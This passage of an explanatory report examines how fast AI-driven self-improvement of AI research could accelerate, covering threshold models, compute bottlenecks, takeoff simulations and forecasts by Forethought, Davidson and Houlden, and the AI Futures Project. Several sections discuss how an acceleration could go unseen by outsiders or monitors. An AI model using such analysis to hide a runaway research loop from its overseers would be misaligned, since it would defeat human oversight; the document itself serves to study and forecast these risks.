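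Policy could also keep r near 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. Growth would then stay roughly exponential, and the data would look much as they do when r is naturally close to 1, but this would depend on the barriers staying in place.

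### The threshold while people still do part of the work

The condition r > 1 applies after full automation, when doubling software efficiency doubles the research labour. While people still do part of the research, a one per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by some smaller amount, s per cent. Replacing L with a quantity proportional to A^s in the growth equation gives

g proportional to A^(sλ−β)

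Progress then accelerates by itself only if s exceeds β/λ, which is 1/r. This threshold is 0.71 if r is 1.4, and 0.5 if r is 2. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself before full automation, and it can do so earlier if r is higher.

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close AI research is to this point. In their version, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

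- The return to research plays the part of r, although it counts computing power as well as labour among the inputs. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the result is 1.
- The second number is how much each additional ECI point raises research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this.
- The third is how many ECI points a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds, which they put at 6.5.

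The product exceeds 1 if the missing number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value using Anthropic's staff. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

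They call the calculation rough, and small changes to it can move the answer a long way in either direction. Staff probably overestimate their gains, and labour is only one part of research effort. If labour counts for a third, roughly its share of the cost of training models when measured by salaries, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. That would put the loop far below the threshold. But the calculation also assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and one estimate listed in the paper is tenfold. Using that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, so the loop would already be sustaining itself.

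An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If each of the first eight points raised productivity by 2% and each of the last eight by 17%, the average would be 9%, but the loop would have crossed the 15% threshold halfway through. Nobody has data showing that this happened, but it's plausible because AI that can only complete lines of code adds little to research, while AI that can run whole experiments may add a lot.

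The paper also has a method that doesn't depend on people rating their own productivity. Under its assumptions, the gain in research effort per point equals the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of between 0.15 and 0.3. For a gain of 15%, a developer would have to spend at least half of its R&D budget on running them, and with the lowest factor even the whole budget would fall just short. The factor comes from a 2023 study, so it may be out of date, and no developer publishes its share of spending. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but without a starting level, that could be a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

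Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it. They cite the same calculation, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The calculation is better evidence that the loop has been strengthening than that it is still too weak to reach the threshold.

### Crossing the threshold without a visible change

If AI takes over more research each year, s rises, and the exponent sλ−β goes from negative to positive. Suppose the exponent starts at −0.2 and rises by 0.2 a year, with software again growing at a rate of 1 a year at the start and everything else held fixed. Growth slows for the first year, until the loop crosses the threshold, where the growth rate reaches its minimum of 0.91. The rate is back to 1 after two years, then reaches 1.43 after three and 5 after four. It reaches 10 about two months later.

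The pace reaches 10 a little over three years after the crossing. For more than half of that time it is below 1.3, and for the first year it is no higher than at the start. A real developer also adds staff and chips, which would raise the pace throughout and could hide the dip altogether.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

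R = χa/σ

Here, a is how strongly more capable AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, an improvement leads to further improvements that more than make up for the growing difficulty, while below 1 its effect dies away over successive generations.

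In one of his scenarios, R starts at 0.75, rises to a peak of about 1.06 and then falls below 1 again as ideas run out. Under his equation and chosen parameters, R stays above 1 for about five years, and the rate of progress changes by only about 1% in that time. Without any feedback, the same advance in capability would have slowed progress by more than a third. The parameters are illustrative and don't come from data, but the result suggests that one sign of a loop just above the threshold may be that progress doesn't slow down when it otherwise would have.

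Near the threshold, the acceleration can become visible only as quickly as the generation time τ allows, where τ is how long the benefits of an improvement take to return to research. A small lead can't grow faster than about ln(R)/τ, however many people and chips a developer adds. If R is 1.05 and τ is half a year, that limit is about 10% a year. Shortening τ would make the acceleration visible sooner, but would also make it faster.

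R can rise above 1 without a more capable model. Suppose a/σ is 1.25 and a company finds a quicker way to check and use the work of its AI systems. If this raises χ from 0.75 to 0.85, R rises from 0.94 to 1.06. Outsiders would see nothing unusual, because the company need not release anything or score higher on any benchmark. In Burtsev's basic model, a company can also make faster progress without changing R at all, by hiring more people or buying more chips. The loop can therefore become self-sustaining without a rapid rise on a capability index, and such a rise is not enough to show that it has.

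Two companies might cross the threshold together even if neither would cross it alone. Suppose two developers each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas, tools and former employees. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so their improvements reinforce each other, but neither company would find a self-sustaining loop in its own data. Monitoring each developer separately could miss this. An index averaged over many kinds of task could also miss an acceleration confined to the skills needed for improving algorithms, because the average would dilute it. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of acceleration more likely in the near term than one across the board.

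### Whether a long doubt counts as a warning

If λ−β is small and stays small, the long period of doubt does no harm. Suppose observers can recognise an acceleration once the pace reaches 1.3. If λ−β is 0.4, that takes 7 months and leaves 20 months before the pace reaches 10. If it is 0.05, that takes 4.6 years and leaves more than 13 years. Both the period of doubt and the remaining time are eight times as long in the second case, but the time a government needs to pass a law doesn't grow in proportion.

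The danger is that the gap may widen while people are still in doubt. Suppose it stays at 0.05 for three years and then jumps to 0.4, because new models can do a kind of research that previously needed people. Just before the jump, an observer who knew the gap exactly would have expected pace 10 to be another 15 years away. Just after it, less than two years remain. If the gap had been −0.05 for those three years, meaning progress was fading, 2.6 years would remain after the jump. People could therefore measure the pace carefully for three years and still learn very little about how much time they had left.

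This is a good reason not to count the ambiguous years as part of the warning unless there is evidence that the loop's strength is stable. Before full automation, the evidence suggests that it is increasing, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. After full automation, r seems more likely to fall than to rise, so a slow acceleration then would be more reassuring.

People disagree about how much a few more years without acceleration would show. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* predicts some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. A commenter replied that the decisive factor may be an ability that people can hardly scale but AI systems eventually could, such as working out good theories from very few experiments. On that view, each model that fails to set off an acceleration shows only that this model wasn't enough.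 The author answered that weak early returns should still count as evidence against a takeoff, because AI systems will at first work much like large numbers of human researchers. Both can be right, since the early years may be much more informative about the start of the process than about its later stages.

Developers could reduce the doubt sooner by measuring the feedback loop directly instead of waiting for the pace of progress to change. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide R&D spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. The best test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this is expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the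 computing power, or both. Their answers would be subjective, but a developer could repeat the survey with every new model, and the answers might change well before the pace of progress does.

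## Warning time when computing power limits progress and when it does not

In the 18-month example, AI progress depends only on the number of researchers, human or artificial. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If extra AI labour can't make up for a shortage of chips, progress can speed up only as fast as people build chip factories, data centres and power plants, and the warning window could last years. If it can, progress could run away within months on machines that one company already has.

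### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops by what AI improves:

- Software: AI systems improve training methods, data and tools. The main delay is the training run of about three months.
- Chip technology: AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories then turns out better chips. Factories need many months to adopt a new design and produce a useful stock.
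- Chip production: AI systems and robots build and run more factories, and mine the raw materials for them. A new factory takes years.

Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have data on how their own staff do it. Chip engineers' work would take longer to automate because they pass on much of their knowledge in person and have to test hardware in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

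The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating once AI runs them. Forethought roughly estimates the chance of this at 50% for software alone (the loop with the shortest delay), 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. In the past, each doubling of research effort on hardware led to about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys, and twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots. The estimate for all three loops together is 90%, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

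Outsiders might see a software loop only as better or cheaper models, and only once the company releases them. Faster progress in chip technology would bring new generations of chips sooner, along with orders for new factory equipment. It would involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, so many people outside the AI company would know about it. A chip production loop would require new mines, factories and power lines well before it produced any extra chips.

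### How much faster research can go on fixed chips

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula like this one:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output and L is research labour. C is now the computing power for experiments, whereas in the growth equation it was the computing power that runs the AI researchers. All three start at 1. ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are fully interchangeable. If it is below 0, research needs both.

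Suppose C stays at 1 and AI labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so R approaches (½)^(1/ρ) and can't exceed it. For ρ = −1 this cap is 2, and for ρ = −0.2 it is 32.

With ρ = −1, the formula describes a project in which people spend half the time thinking and half waiting for the computer, so instant thinking would make the project only twice as fast. With ρ closer to 0, better thinking also saves computer time, because researchers can pick the most informative experiments, run smaller ones and stop the hopeless ones early. How fast progress could get on fixed chips depends on how much computer time good ideas can save. A small difference in ρ has a large effect because a takeoff would multiply labour thousands of times.

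Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to AI, with R as the pace of software progress. The same formula gives the labour figures in this table.

| ρ | Highest pace on fixed chips | Labour needed for pace 2 | Labour needed for pace 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | unlimited | impossible |
| −0.4 | about 6 | 5.2 times | impossible |
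| −0.2 | 32 | 4.5 times | about 800 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 | 4.2 times | 200 times |
| 0 | no cap | 4 times | 100 times |

Except in the first row, doubling the pace takes four to five times the labour, whether or not the pace is close to a cap. Observers who see the pace double therefore learn almost nothing about whether a chip shortage will stop it from reaching 10.

The estimated twenty million AI researchers at OpenAI would be perhaps 5,000 times the human workforce of a frontier company. That much labour would multiply the pace by about 5 if ρ is −0.4, 14 if it is −0.2 and 71 if it is 0. These figures are generous, because the twenty million would occupy the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models, and experiments need chips too.

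The formula gives labour and computing power a weight of one half each, which assumes that they count equally today. These weights matter as much as ρ. Cunningham and colleagues cite a salary share of one third of training costs. If labour's weight is also one third, the cap at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8, and progress never reaches pace 10. If labour's weight is two thirds, the cap rises to 243.

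Progress also couldn't stay at the cap for long, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose unlimited AI labour arrives overnight, ρ is −0.4, and both λ and β are 1. The pace jumps to nearly 6. If computing power for experiments keeps tripling every year, the pace falls below 2 within six months and to 1.4 after a year. With no new chips, progress after a year would be slower than it is today. In the long run, research that depends on chips can progress only about as fast as the stock of chips grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that this stock doubles every seven months. To hold a pace of 10, the stock would have to double about every three weeks.

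All of this assumes that software improvements don't reduce the computing power experiments need. Under that assumption, chips slow the loop even at ρ = 0, where there is no cap. If labour counts for a third of research effort, progress accelerates after full automation only when r is above 3, but the central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. If doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments that can be run, the threshold for r falls back to 1.

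### Evidence on whether labour can replace experiments

The closest evidence used to come from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and Epoch used it to argue that a software-only takeoff would soon stall. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

Forethought gives several reasons why these figures may be too pessimistic for AI research. They come from businesses in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company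 were as good as its best one. If the respondents assumed the same stock of chips, ρ can't be much below −0.4. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be nearer to 0, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around the plentiful input. AI systems might do this in days or weeks.

Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because a cap below 10, and perhaps even one below 30, seems implausible for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. This is an intuition about the point in dispute, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap. Allowing for limited computing power, it puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. It defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) within a year and without more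 hardware.

Within Forethought's preferred range, ρ already affects estimates of warning time when AI labour has grown 1,000-fold. At that point, the formula gives a pace of about 32 if ρ is 0 but only about 10 if it is −0.2. Forethought writes that ρ makes little difference in this range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but that threshold is too high for estimating warning time.

Chan and colleagues rely on a study of AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ) and must be below 1 for a cap to exist. It is the percentage by which companies raise their computing power per employee when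 wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies increased their computing power per employee by more than would be expected from the price change if σ were 1. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, labour can replace computing power so well that there is no cap.

The answer reverses if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses 1% of the computing power of a full run. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while full runs grow a hundredfold, the experiment costs ten times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu find that the cost of such near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if researchers' work couldn't replace the experiments.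 When the estimate is based on near-frontier experiments, σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

More efficient software wouldn't remove this limit. It increases what a company gets from each experiment and each full training run by the same proportion, so a fixed stock of chips still allows the same number of experiments near the frontier. AI systems could get round the limit if they were better than people at using small models to predict how large ones behave. In their model, Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability stays constant.

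Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would distort the estimates unless it was off by the same factor throughout. The version with near-frontier experiments also assumes that the number of these experiments stays constant, so it couldn't detect a company running fewer of them as they became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

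Varying the years, companies and price data moved the simpler estimate between 0.9 and 2.8, and the estimate that accounts for the size of training runs between −0.8 and 0.1. At 0.9, even the simpler estimate implies a cap. The simpler estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, and doing so changes it completely.

Forethought argues against the idea that near-frontier experiments are indispensable. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total computing power, so the number of such experiments anyone could run fell sharply. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the compute limit, but the growing training runs may themselves have produced some of the progress. Chan and colleagues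 point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small gains when it uses little.

If many improvements are of this kind, AI researchers could discover better algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up, so capabilities eventually stop improving on a fixed stock of chips. Their more hopeful explanation is that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever more chips, and would look for different ones if the stock were fixed.

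### What later work adds

The question was still open in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. A newer study looks at a different use of chips, which is running the AI researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more work. If only its efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other.

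Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return to research that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). He then drew random values for each input to reflect its uncertainty, and 49% of the draws led to an explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to one, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

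The 49% isn't an overall probability of a software-only takeoff, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. A shortage of computing power for either could prevent some of the explosions the model predicts. The 49% also counts any explosion that eventually happens, even one that takes a long time to become visible. The model is more useful for choosing leading indicators. AI systems could keep completing longer and longer tasks while efficiency improves too slowly for a takeoff. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

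Experiments inside AI companies could narrow the uncertainty about ρ. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour to keep the cost down. AI labour has another advantage, which is that a company can multiply it by much more than two. With equal weights, the formula gives these results when computing power stays fixed:

| Research labour | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = −0.2 | Output if ρ = 0 |
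|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |

The cheaper survey that Cunningham and colleagues propose would ask research managers how much they could do with twice the staff. The managers would have to distinguish between getting 1.33 times as much done and getting 1.41 times as much done. A trial with a hundred times the AI labour would easily show whether computing power limits progress, provided AI agents can do the researchers' work. The trial would still have to include ideas that matter at the frontier. A team that improves small models on a small budget shows that labour can replace computing power for small models, but the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is about whether such improvements carry over to the largest models.

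### What outsiders could see

If progress depends on new hardware, people outside the AI companies have a good chance of seeing it coming. Data centres need land, permits and electricity long before they run anything, and people near the sites have noticed early enough to block some of them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

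Construction shows how much computing power will exist, but not how its owners will use it. The world's stock of AI chips already grows about 3.3-fold a year, largely for ordinary commercial reasons, and a build-up for self-improving research might look the same. Watching construction is more useful for setting an upper limit on progress. If ρ is clearly negative, the chips and buildings due over the next two years limit how much progress is possible in that time, but if labour can replace experiments, they do not.

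Companies can also move chips they already have into research. The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. The world's stock of chips usually grows only about 1.8-fold in that time, so most of the change must have come from using chips differently, which nobody could have detected by counting data centres.

Such a shift can raise the cap, because doubling C doubles the highest possible R. Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve customers and half for experiments, and ρ is −0.4. If it moves all its chips to experiments, the cap rises from about 6 to about 11, which is enough to run briefly at pace 10 without new chips. The company could do this only once, and its customers would notice. A smaller shift might lead to higher prices or tighter usage limits, but a surge in demand could also cause these.

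A software-only takeoff would be easier to hide, but it might still show up in falling prices. More efficient software makes models cheaper to run, and competition pushes companies to pass on part of the saving. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which the price of a given level of AI performance fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. On a logarithmic scale, the fastest decline was about three times as fast as the slowest. A tripling of the pace could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between tests. Cheaper hardware also accounts for part of the fall.

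Prices and released models also show only what a company chooses to sell. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. A company that expected a takeoff might keep its most efficient model for its own researchers. Hardware data would not easily make up for this missing information because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are uncertain.

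In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, better software and chip technology are not enough to cause an explosion without new factories. The explosion then starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and gives years of visible warning before it becomes extremely fast. In another scenario, a rapid software takeoff slows down after making AI about 1,000 times as efficient, and slower growth through hardware follows. In the 18-month example, progress reaches pace 10 when software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. A chip shortage that stopped the acceleration only at 1,000 times would therefore come too late to prevent runaway progress, and the years of visible construction would begin after it.

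## What takeoff simulations say in months and years

The growth equation gives one schedule for each choice of r, starting rate and limit on what software can do, and nobody knows which choice is right. Forecasters who want dates usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, as Tadepalli did. They draw random values for the unknowns many times and treat the share of runs in which progress gets far enough within a year as the probability that it will. The simulation adds no evidence about the inputs, so if the range for an input is a guess, the probability is partly a guess too.

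Tom Davidson built an early compute-centric takeoff model in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. The model converts that gap into time by having AI speed up research as it takes over more tasks. With Davidson's settings, the model put the arrival of AI that can do almost everything people can in 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives median arrival dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

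Most of the warning time would have to come from the stretch between 20% and 100%, which the best-known later simulation mostly leaves out.

### Starting the clock at full automation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their main simulation when a developer deploys AI systems that can do all of its research. They assume that thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They hold computing power constant from then on. Because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, software then has to improve twice as fast as before to keep total progress at its old pace.

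The results depend mainly on these parameters:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the AI systems start work. It ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is how much further software can improve before nothing more can be got out of the chips. It ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten, or about as many years of progress at recent rates.

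A fourth parameter, the gain from more parallel researchers, plays the part of λ and affects how sharply the pace changes.

Each run advances one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden count gains in ability as extra researchers, so they assume that software has recently doubled every three months, which is faster than most estimates. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days. Whether later doublings are faster or slower depends on r, which falls a little after each doubling and reaches 0 when software hits its limit.

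At least three years of total AI progress happen within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years in 18%. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60% and 20% because they think at most one significant figure should be taken seriously. They also report that in 41% of runs, three years of progress happen within four months. That is an average pace of nine years of progress per year, so about two in five runs reach or come close to runaway progress as defined here.

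The typical run is much slower. With every parameter at its median, the published equations give a total pace of 4 on the first day, which rises to a little over 5 after four or five months and then declines. The first year still brings more than four years of progress, but the pace never gets near 10. At the other extreme, about one draw in six has an initial speed-up above 20, which puts the total pace above 10 from the first day and leaves no warning time within the simulation.

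Davidson and Houlden also simulate a version that starts earlier. AI help adds 10% to the pace of software progress at first, and its contribution rises over five years to the maximum drawn for that run. Ten years of progress then fit into one year in 32% of runs, compared with 17% without the gradual start. They attribute the increase to other inputs they changed: the median r is 1.7 instead of 1.2, and the limits are three orders of magnitude further away, because researchers have used up fewer of the easy improvements at the earlier date. The simulation can't show whether the gradual stage would last long enough to give five years of warning, because its length is an input, based on how long Davidson and Houlden expect computing power to keep growing rapidly.

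### How much the guesses matter

The next table varies one parameter at a time and holds the others at their medians. Its figures come from the published equations, and Davidson and Houlden do not report them. With every parameter at its median, three years of progress take about seven months.

| Parameter | Time for three years of progress at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 30 months | 2 months |
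| Returns to research, r (0.4 or 3.6) | effectively never | under 3 months |
| Distance to limits (6 or 16 years of progress) | 10 months | 7 months |
| Gain from more parallel researchers (0.15 or 0.6) | 8 months | 6 months |

Changing the initial speed-up lengthens or shortens the whole timeline in proportion, while r determines whether three years' worth of progress happens at all. The limits on software have little effect on that result, but they matter a lot for ten years' worth of progress. Davidson and Houlden say ten years' worth probably requires limits more than ten orders of magnitude away and an r that stays high until software gets close to them.

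The two most important inputs, the initial speed-up and r, are hard to measure. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden draw on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply software progress about 10 times as fast when they were asked directly and 28 times as fast when they were asked about each source of the speed-up separately. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, below all three, partly because AI systems that arrive before full automation will already have made some of the easier improvements. For r, they start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and make five rough adjustments, which raise it to 4 and then lower it to 1.2.

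Their estimate of the distance to the limits is even more speculative. They compare the computation needed to train the first fully automated researchers with what a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime, and get a gap of 2 to 6 factors of ten. They then estimate that learning more efficiently than a brain, for example by using more and better data or algorithms that aren't limited by the size of a skull, could add another 4 to 14 factors of ten. They cut the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap.

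Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and acknowledge that it is subject to "garbage in, garbage out". They argue that the broad pattern holds even if the numbers are wrong: over a year, progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but 30 times would take a major change in how AI works. They say the pattern also holds in their other versions of the model, and they provide an online tool for readers who prefer different inputs.

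This reply is only partly convincing. Adding the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the results (the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 19%), because in this version retraining slows the later decline as well as the acceleration. But both alternative versions keep the same range for the initial speed-up, so if that range is wrong, all the versions are wrong.

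It may be too high because the model sets ρ at 0, which means a shortage of chips never puts a ceiling on the pace. At the −0.4 estimated for manufacturing, the ceiling is about 6 for software, or 3 for AI progress as a whole. About three fifths of Davidson and Houlden's draws begin above that ceiling, so someone who finds the −0.4 estimate persuasive should give much less weight to the fast runs.

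### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts its simulations before full automation and lets computing power grow. It measures progress by milestones:

- An automated coder can do all the coding at a leading AI company and replace its entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI R&D, and its judgement about research matches that of the best human researcher.
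- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, but this helps less and less as the company runs short of computing power for them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up research after extra code has stopped being useful. The resulting research improves software, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute then produce AI systems with better coding and taste, and the calculation repeats.

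To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the December 2025 version extended the trend in METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. The group guessed what task length would be enough to replace a coding staff. Its own members found this unsatisfactory, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, their favourite, extends the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers.

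What happens after the automated coder depends mostly on how fast AI's research taste improves. In the model used for *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 70% as long as the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only thing driving progress after full automation. The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings would take 2.2 times as long as the first one in the fast case and 3.6 times as long in the slow case, while ten would take 3.2 times and 26 times as long. The doublings got faster in 38% of the December 2025 model's runs, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model.

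With Eli Lifland's parameters, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year in 26% of runs and in under three years in 43%, so the median was above three years. Lifland himself raised these chances to 30% and 60%, which brings the median below three years. He did so mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, factories and the wider economy, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips.

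Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave median estimates of 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman AI researcher. That suggests about a year between them, although his median estimate of the gap itself could be different.

In the model, automating coding earlier also tends to leave less time afterwards. Among runs that automate coding as early as 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the *AI 2027* model did, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this link is real, because a late start would give companies more time to accumulate chips, which could make the eventual takeoff extremely fast.

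### The update of November 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its date for automated coding three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* model. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median dates for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. The dates barely changed in August.

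Then METR published its findings about Anthropic. It put the overall pace of progress at about 2 and guessed that around 80% of the increase was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into an AI-driven pace of 1.7, which was much faster than the forecasters had expected. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, AI sped up progress that much by November in fewer than 4% of the August runs.

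A pace of 1.7 is more surprising than it sounds, because it implies a much larger rise in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the rise needed to double overall progress. Growth in training compute still contributes at its old rate, so software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. A company with that much help is much closer to automating its research than one whose staff are 1.7 times as productive.

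All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. The group compared several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with an AI-driven pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
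| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much extra help each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Most of the methods depend on numbers from Anthropic, and the group says METR's report was the biggest single influence on its forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the heavily redacted report "is missing too much".

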